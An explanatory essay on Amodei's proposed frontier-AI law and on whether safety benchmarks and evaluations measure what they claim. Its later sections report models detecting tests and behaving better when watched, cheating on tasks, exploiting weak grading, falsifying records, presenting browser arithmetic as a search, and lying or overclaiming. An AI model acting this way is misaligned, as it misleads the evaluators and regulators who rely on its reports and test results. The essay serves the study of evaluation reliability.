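On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a US law on the most advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers needed to slow down enough to develop AI safely.

Under the proposals described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access".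 If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release or stop the company from training it.

Amodei also wants a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. A model with significantly greater capabilities could not help develop later models until after a waiting period, which VandeHei and Allen give as 60 to 90 days. Another rule would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

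Casper and colleagues' argument supports only part of this plan. It supports risk assessments, incident reports and embedded evaluators, because these would produce evidence. The waiting period and the power to block a model are substantive rules, and Casper and colleagues accept that such rules may sometimes have to wait for better science. Amodei therefore needs a separate argument for these two measures. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that risk prevention needed time to catch up with capabilities. The November essay adds that voluntary restraint is not enough, because a single company that refuses to cooperate could put the public at risk.

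Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, 14 days would be about 12% of the time between models, and 90 days would be 75%. Older models could still help with research during the wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate, and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. The experiment would be more useful if Anthropic reported what its staff learned about each model during the two weeks, since that would help legislators decide how long a waiting period should be.

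David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. He argued that the rules would impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb", and would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $10 million evaluation is 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 10% of the budget of one that spends $100 million.

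The law could avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies, and Amodei's proposals do concern frontier models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few guard rails remain. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored small models. Including them would address this concern but make Sacks's objection much stronger.

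Sacks suspects a commercial motive behind a call to regulate, while Casper and colleagues suspected one behind a call to wait. Either could be right, because a large company may benefit from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and a small one may benefit from having no rules. These motives are little help in judging whether Amodei's law would work, but they are a good reason to keep companies from writing its details. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticises Trump for saying that no regulation is needed, and also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. Sacks would leave more to them, and said in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their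 tech is safe* (2026).

### What would regulators measure?

To block a model for posing an unacceptable risk, an agency would need a way to measure that risk. Cotra writes that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a more powerful AI system would work against the people in charge of it. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to know whether training has taught the models to game those tests. Cotra also doubts that auditors can do much yet, because companies rarely make structured, standardised safety claims for them to check.

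Cotra proposes making the evidence itself transparent, since nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. This goes further than giving evaluators access to a company, because an evaluator with excellent access may still produce nothing that outsiders can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines this problem.

Better disclosure would not improve the tests researchers have now. In September 2026, *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) described an urgent need for better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. People on both sides of the argument about timing could support that, because a legislature would need such tools whether it was waiting for better evidence or enforcing a law it had already passed. Until they exist, officials who use a power like the one Amodei proposes will have to rely heavily on their own judgement.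 Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to keep their decisions from being arbitrary or secretive, but even a fair process could let a dangerous model through if the tests measure something other than safety.

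## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Researchers cannot measure harmfulness directly, so they use safety benchmarks to infer it from something they can count, such as refusals. Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark's score measures what its makers say it measures. It matters a great deal once a law sets a passing score, because companies will then work to improve their scores, and people are safer only if harm falls as scores rise.

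### From an idea of harm to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level framework that social scientists use to measure disputed ideas such as democracy. The meaning of "harmful answer" changes between levels.

The background concept is everything that people mean by a term. The term "harmful answer", for example, might cover instructions for a crime, an insult, wrong medical advice, or a cold reply to a suicidal teenager. The systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen from these meanings, such as "an answer with specific details that would help someone commit a crime". Whoever writes that definition should be able to explain why it excludes the insult, the medical advice and the cold reply.

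Testers build the instrument to apply the definition. For harmful answers, it is usually a list of prompts and a scorer. The scorer consists of a language model that judges the answers, written instructions for that model, and a rule for turning its verdicts into a number. The last level is the score, such as "12% of answers were harmful".

Objections to a safety benchmark can be conceptual, about how it defines harm, or operational, about how it measures harm. A doctor who complains that the definition ignores bad medical advice is raising a conceptual objection, which can't be resolved by improving the judge that scores the answers. If the judge marks every long answer as harmful, the objection is operational, and rewriting the definition would not help. Wallach and colleagues illustrate the difference with a test for text that demeans social groups. In their example, people with disabilities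 might raise the conceptual objection that the definition leaves out calling them "inspirational", and an auditor might find an operational fault, such as a bug that drops one kind of insult from the total.

Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a tool for measuring it, without first defining the concept precisely. Two well-known stereotype benchmarks, for example, used only broad definitions of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one, so it is unclear exactly what such benchmarks measure.

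Researchers have no true value to check a harmfulness score against, so they compare tests with one another. Two tests of harmfulness should rank models similarly (convergent validity) and should agree less closely with tests of other properties than with each other (discriminant validity).

### The same answers under five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared five popular benchmarks. All five take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, so one might expect them to agree. The researchers separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer, then ran every set of prompts through every scorer, for 25 combinations.

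The study tested 13 small open models. Four were widely used general models, three were "abliterated" (altered to stop them refusing), and six had been trained further, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts came from the scoring.

The prompts from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions gave the most extreme result.

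| Scorer | What makes an answer unsafe | Share of ForbiddenQuestions answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It does not refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for breaking a usage policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

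The 97% is weak evidence about the models, because the ForbiddenQuestions scorer also rated nearly all answers to the other prompts unsafe. It uses an older, small language model that checks for any sign of an answer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left this scorer out of their comparisons between models, but the other four scorers' results still ranged from 12% to 45%. Published averages can hide such gaps. StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench gave almost the same average on their own prompts, 0.21 and 0.20, but one scorer rated nearly four times as many of the ForbiddenQuestions answers unsafe as the other did.

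A model's unsafe rate varied more when only the scorer changed (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than when only the prompts changed (9.9 points). But scorers mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and the difference was borderline statistically significant, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. A safer conclusion is that scorers matter at least as much as prompts, although people who quote a benchmark result seldom mention the scorer.

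JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most consistent results across different prompts, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute to its strict rule. The results may be consistent partly because a scorer that finds few unsafe answers has less room to vary. A consistent scorer can also repeat the same mistake, such as marking vague answers as safe when they would still help a criminal.

#### Which models changed places

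Some models kept roughly the same rank throughout. Gemma-2, a general model, was among the three safest under every combination, and two of the abliterated models, whose refusals had been deliberately removed, were always among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved much more. One finance model spanned nine places in a ranking of thirteen, and another finance model and a medical model spanned six each. A buyer or regulator would most want a test for these middle models, because a model with its refusals removed is already suspect without one.

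#### Which harms the benchmarks agreed on

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared rankings for ten categories of harm. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. By the rule about scales and tape measures, the first figure in each row should be higher than the second.

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
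| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The first four categories pass, but by at most 0.03, which means very little with 13 models. The large gap is between the top six categories, on which the benchmarks broadly agree, and the bottom three, on which they do not. The second column is high almost everywhere, probably because a model that refuses one kind of request tends to refuse the others. Including three models that rarely refuse anything would strengthen that pattern.

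The 0.84 figure is encouraging for a fraud rule like the one imagined at the start, but it describes rankings, and a law with a pass level depends on scores. Two scorers can rank models in the same order even if one marks nearly four times as many answers as unsafe. A limit of 20% unsafe answers would therefore have no fixed meaning unless the law specified the scorer.

When Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts that divided the scorers most, they found many grey areas. Some prompts asked how people can use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some scorers objected to any substantial explanation, while others objected only to usable steps. Scorers also disagreed about models that refused and then explained the topic anyway.

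The study used small open models, which may behave differently from the products of leading companies, whose refusals are often longer and more nuanced. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name, so "privacy" may cover different requests in different benchmarks. They did not separate the effect of the judge model from that of its instructions or its scale. They had no human verdicts for comparison, so the results show that the scorers disagree but not which one is right.

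### Larger comparisons

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models from many developers on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks on which the models scored too similarly or the output format distorted the results. Among the rest, capability benchmarks with the same label, such as "knowledge", ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

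A shared format predicted agreement between tests better than a shared concept did. In one analysis, sharing a format (multiple choice, free text that a program checks, or free text that a language model judges) had about twice the effect of sharing a concept. When Desai and colleagues grouped the formats into just two categories, tests judged by a language model and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. This is consistent with Khan and Hadfield-Menell's result and comes from a much broader set of models.

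Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are named for. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, includes questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model may choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

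Desai and colleagues warn against treating every weak correlation as a defect. A newborn's Apgar score adds up ratings of five signs that need not rise and fall together, and the total is still useful. Safety may also have parts that vary independently. The warning is fair, but weakly correlated benchmarks still can't substitute for one another, even if they have the same name.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested newer models and found that changing the question format can reverse a comparison between them. One part of the study used the same questions, in multiple-choice and open-ended form, to test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. GPT-5.2 avoided sycophancy in 57% of multiple-choice answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 42%. In open-ended answers, the figures were 60% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for Opus, so a company choosing the less sycophantic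 model could pick either one, depending on the format. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of the change may come from the scoring.

Gringras also asked whether one could combine four safety benchmarks into a single score. A statistic called G, which runs from 0 to 1, estimates how much of the difference between models' average scores would persist if testers chose other benchmarks and set-ups of the same kind. The estimate was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.88). Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this work as finding "near-zero" agreement, but the October 2026 version is less definite. The calculation included only five models, so the combined score could be worthless or very good. Gringras concludes that nobody should use such a score to decide whether to release a model, which seems right even though the study cannot show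 that the score is useless. Opus 4.6 was also the main model used to build the testing software, and Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work.

#### The 2024 finding on general capability

These studies follow an older worry that safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of several dozen models a capability score, based on the pattern that best explained the models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks correlated with that score. For chat models, the correlation was 79% for MT-Bench and 62% for Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences. Capability tests correlated with one another at 68% on average. Developers could therefore raise their results on such benchmarks by training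 a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

Both benchmarks measure how much people like a model's answers, so the result is not very surprising. Other safety benchmarks did better. Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40% as low, but they did not claim that a low figure makes a benchmark good. A test that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero. A high figure is not always a fault either, since better knowledge of chemistry would make the school assistant safer.

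Two years later, Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in part of the field, where benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. The pattern did not hold for refusal. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but tests of these two kinds of refusal measured different things.

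### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

A safety benchmark can accurately measure the risks it covers and still leave out most of what people mean by safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170, or 81%, tested only for risks that researchers already knew, typically with a fixed list of prompts. Another 33 searched for new ways to trigger known risks, and only two looked for unforeseen risks. About two-thirds of the 210 relied on single exchanges, although a user can keep asking after the first response.

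In 166 benchmarks, or 79%, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, in which a rude joke and a recipe for nerve gas each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks graded how severe a harm was, and 14 of those had a principled basis for their grades, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indications of a trend. Even if they misjudged a few dozen, most benchmarks would still lack severity grades.

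#### From refusal rates to real requests

A failure rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence.

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots. The model refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm, and 0.05% of real requests were about self-harm. Multiplying the 2.2% of prompts it didn't refuse by that prevalence gives 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or an estimated 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million requests.

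| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,014 |

The last two results differ from the figures Yu and colleagues print (about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content), which do not follow from their formula. The correction changes the order. Although violence has the lowest refusal rate, sexual content produces almost six times as many unrefused requests because people ask for it much more often.

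Based on refusal rates alone, the model fails about seven times as often on sexual content as on self-harm. After the correction, it fails about 800 times as often. Whether sexual content is the bigger problem still depends on severity. If one bad answer about self-harm does as much damage as 1,000 pieces of unwanted sexual content, the 11 self-harm failures do more total damage than the 9,014 sexual content failures.

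The formula assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's prompts. Many requests for sexual content probably come from adults writing fiction, while a benchmark consists of prompts that a model should refuse. A request that the model doesn't refuse also does not necessarily lead to harm. The figures are best for comparing orders of magnitude, as Yu and colleagues intend.

A trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers measured how often models gave poor answers and estimated the resulting burden of potential harm. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave answers below a "good" standard 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A pass mark based on the rate of poor answers would treat the two models alike, although a regulator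 with a limited number of inspectors should probably start with ChatGPT.

Adding severity requires more assumptions. In another example, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a platform with 3.65 million queries a year. They assume that 1% of queries are relevant attempts to get round the model's safeguards and that 0.6% of those succeed, which gives 219 failures. If 0.2% of failures lead to legal liability, at about $31,600 each, the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. The 1% covers jailbreak-like queries on any subject, because nobody knows how many concern copyright. Yu and colleagues reply that engineers in nuclear power and aviation also work with incomplete estimates, and use them to find the largest risks rather than to predict exact losses. That defence is stronger for copyright, where courts have put a price on the harm, than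 for harm to a suicidal teenager.

### Failures that better practice could fix

Some of these problems are ordinary mistakes. When Gringras compared software for building agents, a program that extracted multiple-choice answers treated the word "I" in phrases such as "I can determine that" as option I. The bug made two products appear 48 percentage points apart on a test of factual recall. After Gringras corrected it, the gap was 15 points. The statistics showed no sign of the error, which Gringras found only by reading the models' answers.

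*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model gives 12 harmful answers to 100 prompts and another gives 18. If the prompts are independent draws, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +16 percentage points, so the second model could be the safer one. Most of the benchmarks tested capabilities such as reasoning, so the 16% figure describes the field in general, not safety benchmarks in particular.

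Of the 445 papers, 53% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. In their checklist for better benchmarks, Bean and colleagues advise researchers to define what they are measuring, choose representative tasks, check that the required answer format is not causing failures, and test any software that extracts the answers.

Testers can also check whether their judges are reliable, but raw agreement is misleading. Two judges who each call 90% of answers safe at random will agree 82% of the time. If two judges with that same 90% rate agree on 85% of answers, they have done little better than chance, and would score only about 0.17 out of 1 on a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no such statistic. Caban picked the papers to illustrate different kinds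 of failure, so the true share may be lower. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may release a product or has complied with a law. The language-model judges in the international fraud exercise often disagreed with the human annotators, and would probably have scored well below that minimum.

Reliable judges can still agree on something false, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell want more than agreement statistics. They ask testers to publish the judge's version, instructions, scale and threshold, and to show whether a result holds when the scorer changes. They also ask testers to recheck judges against current models' answers, which might have exposed the flaws in the ForbiddenQuestions scorer long ago. These steps take time and money but no new theory of safety. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, so the makers of a new benchmark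 can compare it with existing ones fairly cheaply.

### Disagreements about values

An explanation of how stalkers misuse surveillance cameras may help a victim or a stalker. A benchmark that counts any such explanation as unsafe guards against helping stalkers, while one that counts only usable steps as unsafe leaves more room for journalism and self-defence. Better benchmarking practice will not settle which to use, because the choice depends on how much risk people will accept in exchange for useful information.

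Similar choices are common. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of benchmark papers defined what they measured, but that almost half of those definitions were contested, citing "harmlessness" as an example. If reducing harmful answers also leads to more refusals of innocent requests, somebody has to decide how many extra refusals are acceptable for each harmful answer prevented. Severity grades require a similar judgment about how much worse one harm is than another.

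People also judge the same answer differently. Yu and colleagues cite research in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and ratings of emotional awareness differed by race and politics. A majority vote would reduce these ratings to one label and could erase the view of the group that a harmful answer affects most. Testers who recorded a real difference of opinion would then score lower on measures of agreement.

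Researchers who use a popular benchmark may adopt its makers' choices without noticing. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic language that became an accepted standard despite known biases. HarmEval used Perspective API to select its prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers disagreed more about those prompts than about any others, perhaps because the tool picks out offensive wording rather than requests with a clearly harmful answer.

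Benchmarks probably disagree about privacy, political campaigning and hate partly because people do, but careless labels could produce the same low correlations. Based on the four levels, one way to distinguish these causes would be for several teams to build separate tests from one written definition of, say, a privacy violation. If their scores still disagreed, the tests would be at fault. If the scores agreed, the earlier disagreement must have been largely about what counts as a violation, and more engineering would not remove it.

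Wallach and colleagues see a practical advantage in writing the definition down first, because policymakers and members of affected groups can debate a paragraph of plain language, while few of them could debate the code that grades answers. A legislature could state whether general explanations count as harmful answers and leave the prompts and statistics to specialists.

### Can imperfect scores still be useful?

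Defenders of current benchmarks can accept nearly all of this criticism and still argue that a rough test is better than none. Wallach and colleagues report hearing from people who think current evaluations "kind of work". *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise treats benchmark scores as useful evidence that needs careful interpretation, although it found no single safety protocol that testers apply consistently to the leading models.

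Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results support this reply, because the clearest cases at both ends of their ranking hardly changed position. A website that hosts open models could use several benchmarks to find the models that refuse almost nothing, and the choice of benchmarks would make little difference.

The reply is weaker for the models that most safety laws cover. Leading companies all train their models to refuse, so the scores are often close together. In Gringras's open-ended version of BBQ, every model scored between 97.5% and 100%. Differences that small can easily come from the scorer or from chance. Even the safest of thirteen models may also not be safe enough for a school or a hospital.

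A bad score on a safety benchmark is stronger evidence than a good one. If a strict scorer finds usable criminal instructions in half of a model's answers, the model has a serious problem under any definition of harm. A model with almost no unsafe answers may be safe, but it may also refuse harmless requests, fail on prompts that nobody thought to include, or give safe answers only when it detects a test.

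## Whether test results hold outside the test

Many models can detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers might miss dangerous abilities before release. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within a few months.

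### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Researchers can ask a model whether it is looking at a test, or they can look for signs that it has noticed on its own. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did both with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They gave transcripts of the model's work to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They also had a model search GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks that it was in a test of alignment, or whether it acts as its developers intend. They checked separately for "metagaming", a broader habit of reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the model.

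| Source of transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The copy recognised nearly every test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often doing schoolwork or trying out the model. Recognising a mathematics exam matters little, because the right answer is the same in or out of an exam. It matters more in a test for scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes), because a model might behave better during the test than in use.

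An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. A model misbehaves in 1% of conversations that it takes for tests and in 10% of those it takes for real. If it recognises tests as well as GPT-5.2 does, testers will see a misbehaviour rate of about 1%. Among the public, the rate will be

5.38% × 1% + 94.62% × 10% = 9.5%.

This assumes that the model suspects a test whenever it can and always acts on that suspicion. GPT-5.2 probably doesn't, since it mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of the scheming tests. But a model may notice a test without saying so in its chain of thought.

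OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) shows that developers can make a model more aware of being tested without trying to. During one stage of training for o3, an earlier model, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked on being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the stage was meant only to improve its abilities and contained no alignment exercises. Between that stage and release, metagaming (reasoning about tests or oversight) fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a test that tempted the model to falsify records, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell the difference.

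### What a model thinks a test is for

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers removed a model's reasoning about being tested. The model then acted covertly more often.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a newer OpenAI study, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real work. During long tasks, the agents came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles and had to decide how to respond. Surprisingly, all six succeeded less often in the tests than in real use.

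Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference to the success rate, but stating the test's purpose changed it substantially, with correct and false statements moving it in opposite directions. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports a swing of up to 74 percentage points for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Few pass levels would be meaningful if a model's score could change that much on the same tasks.

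The likely explanation is that models often guess a test's purpose wrongly. An agent that meets a warning might assume that the test measures persistence and carry on, although the testers wanted it to stop. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning also differed most between tests and real use. This is only a correlation, but the experiment with stated purposes makes a causal link more plausible.

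*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Anthropic's models that found the more familiar effect, in which models behave better when told they are being tested. The models were given a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Telling them, in one added sentence, that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of attempts with a shortcut from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

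This may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The experiment took a couple of days and used the wording that had looked most revealing in earlier work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The rest of the post is at least as worrying for anyone who relies on scores. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on a larger benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But after reading the transcripts and trying a more ordinary task, peralice thought the two models lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about equally often.

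A safety test score may be too high because the model recognised the test, or too low because the model misunderstood it. A regulator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Sometimes testers can't reach a conclusion at all. According to a thread by Ivanov on the forum LessWrong, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, said it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model showed strong evaluation awareness.

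Cheating causes a similar problem in capability tests. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on a set of software tasks, but the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. The model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. For example, if a model solves 70 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 10, its score is 70% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success, and 87.5% if those 20 tasks are left out. A law with an 80% capability threshold would have to specify which scoring method applies.

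### How evaluators respond

One response is to make tests more like real use. Williams and colleagues took old ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grader then counted several kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

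The replays also let the researchers forecast how often a new model would misbehave and check the forecast after release. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 comparable cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of the 13.

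The forecasts of exact rates were less successful. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, although they did better where rates had changed a lot. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

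Agents are harder to replay because they edit files and send requests to other computers. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier sessions. A third model then tried to pick the real session from pairs of real and imitated ones. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked the code and records, the third model chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

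Replays are much better suited to common harms than to catastrophes. If one conversation in ten million involves a serious attempt to make a pathogen, a sample of 1.3 million has only a 12% chance of including one. For such requests, testers still need artificial cases, which models more easily recognise as tests.

Outsiders also lack the best data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, the public collection of conversations that Yu and colleagues used to estimate how often people make harmful requests, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. That accuracy is of some use to academics, but a regulator would want higher accuracy before blocking a product.

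Developers and evaluators are also trying to check the tests themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that stress-test a model's alignment. The research organisation Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has agreed to spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. In its guidance, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to explain how they checked for shortcuts that earn undeserved credit and for refusals that obscure the result.

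IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers keep models' reasoning readable, give independent evaluators standard access and strengthen safeguards after release. The last recommendation seems the safest, because it helps even if testers never solve the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. Readable reasoning is useful now, but o3's falsified records show how hard it is to interpret what a model's reasoning leaves out.

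### Biology exams and laboratory work

Even when a model answers test questions honestly and to the best of its ability, its answers may make little difference to what people do. This matters for biological weapons because developers have often relied on question-and-answer tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

Models do very well on some of these tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) asked difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% right, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. One might expect a beginner with such an assistant to do much better in a laboratory than a beginner without one.

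Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus from genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned them to work either with AI models or with only the internet. The trial therefore measured uplift, with internet access as the baseline for marginal risk. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

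AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the core set of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed an important effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group. If AI had really doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time.

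Results on the individual tasks weakly suggested that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues combined the results in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people somewhat or more than doubled their chances.

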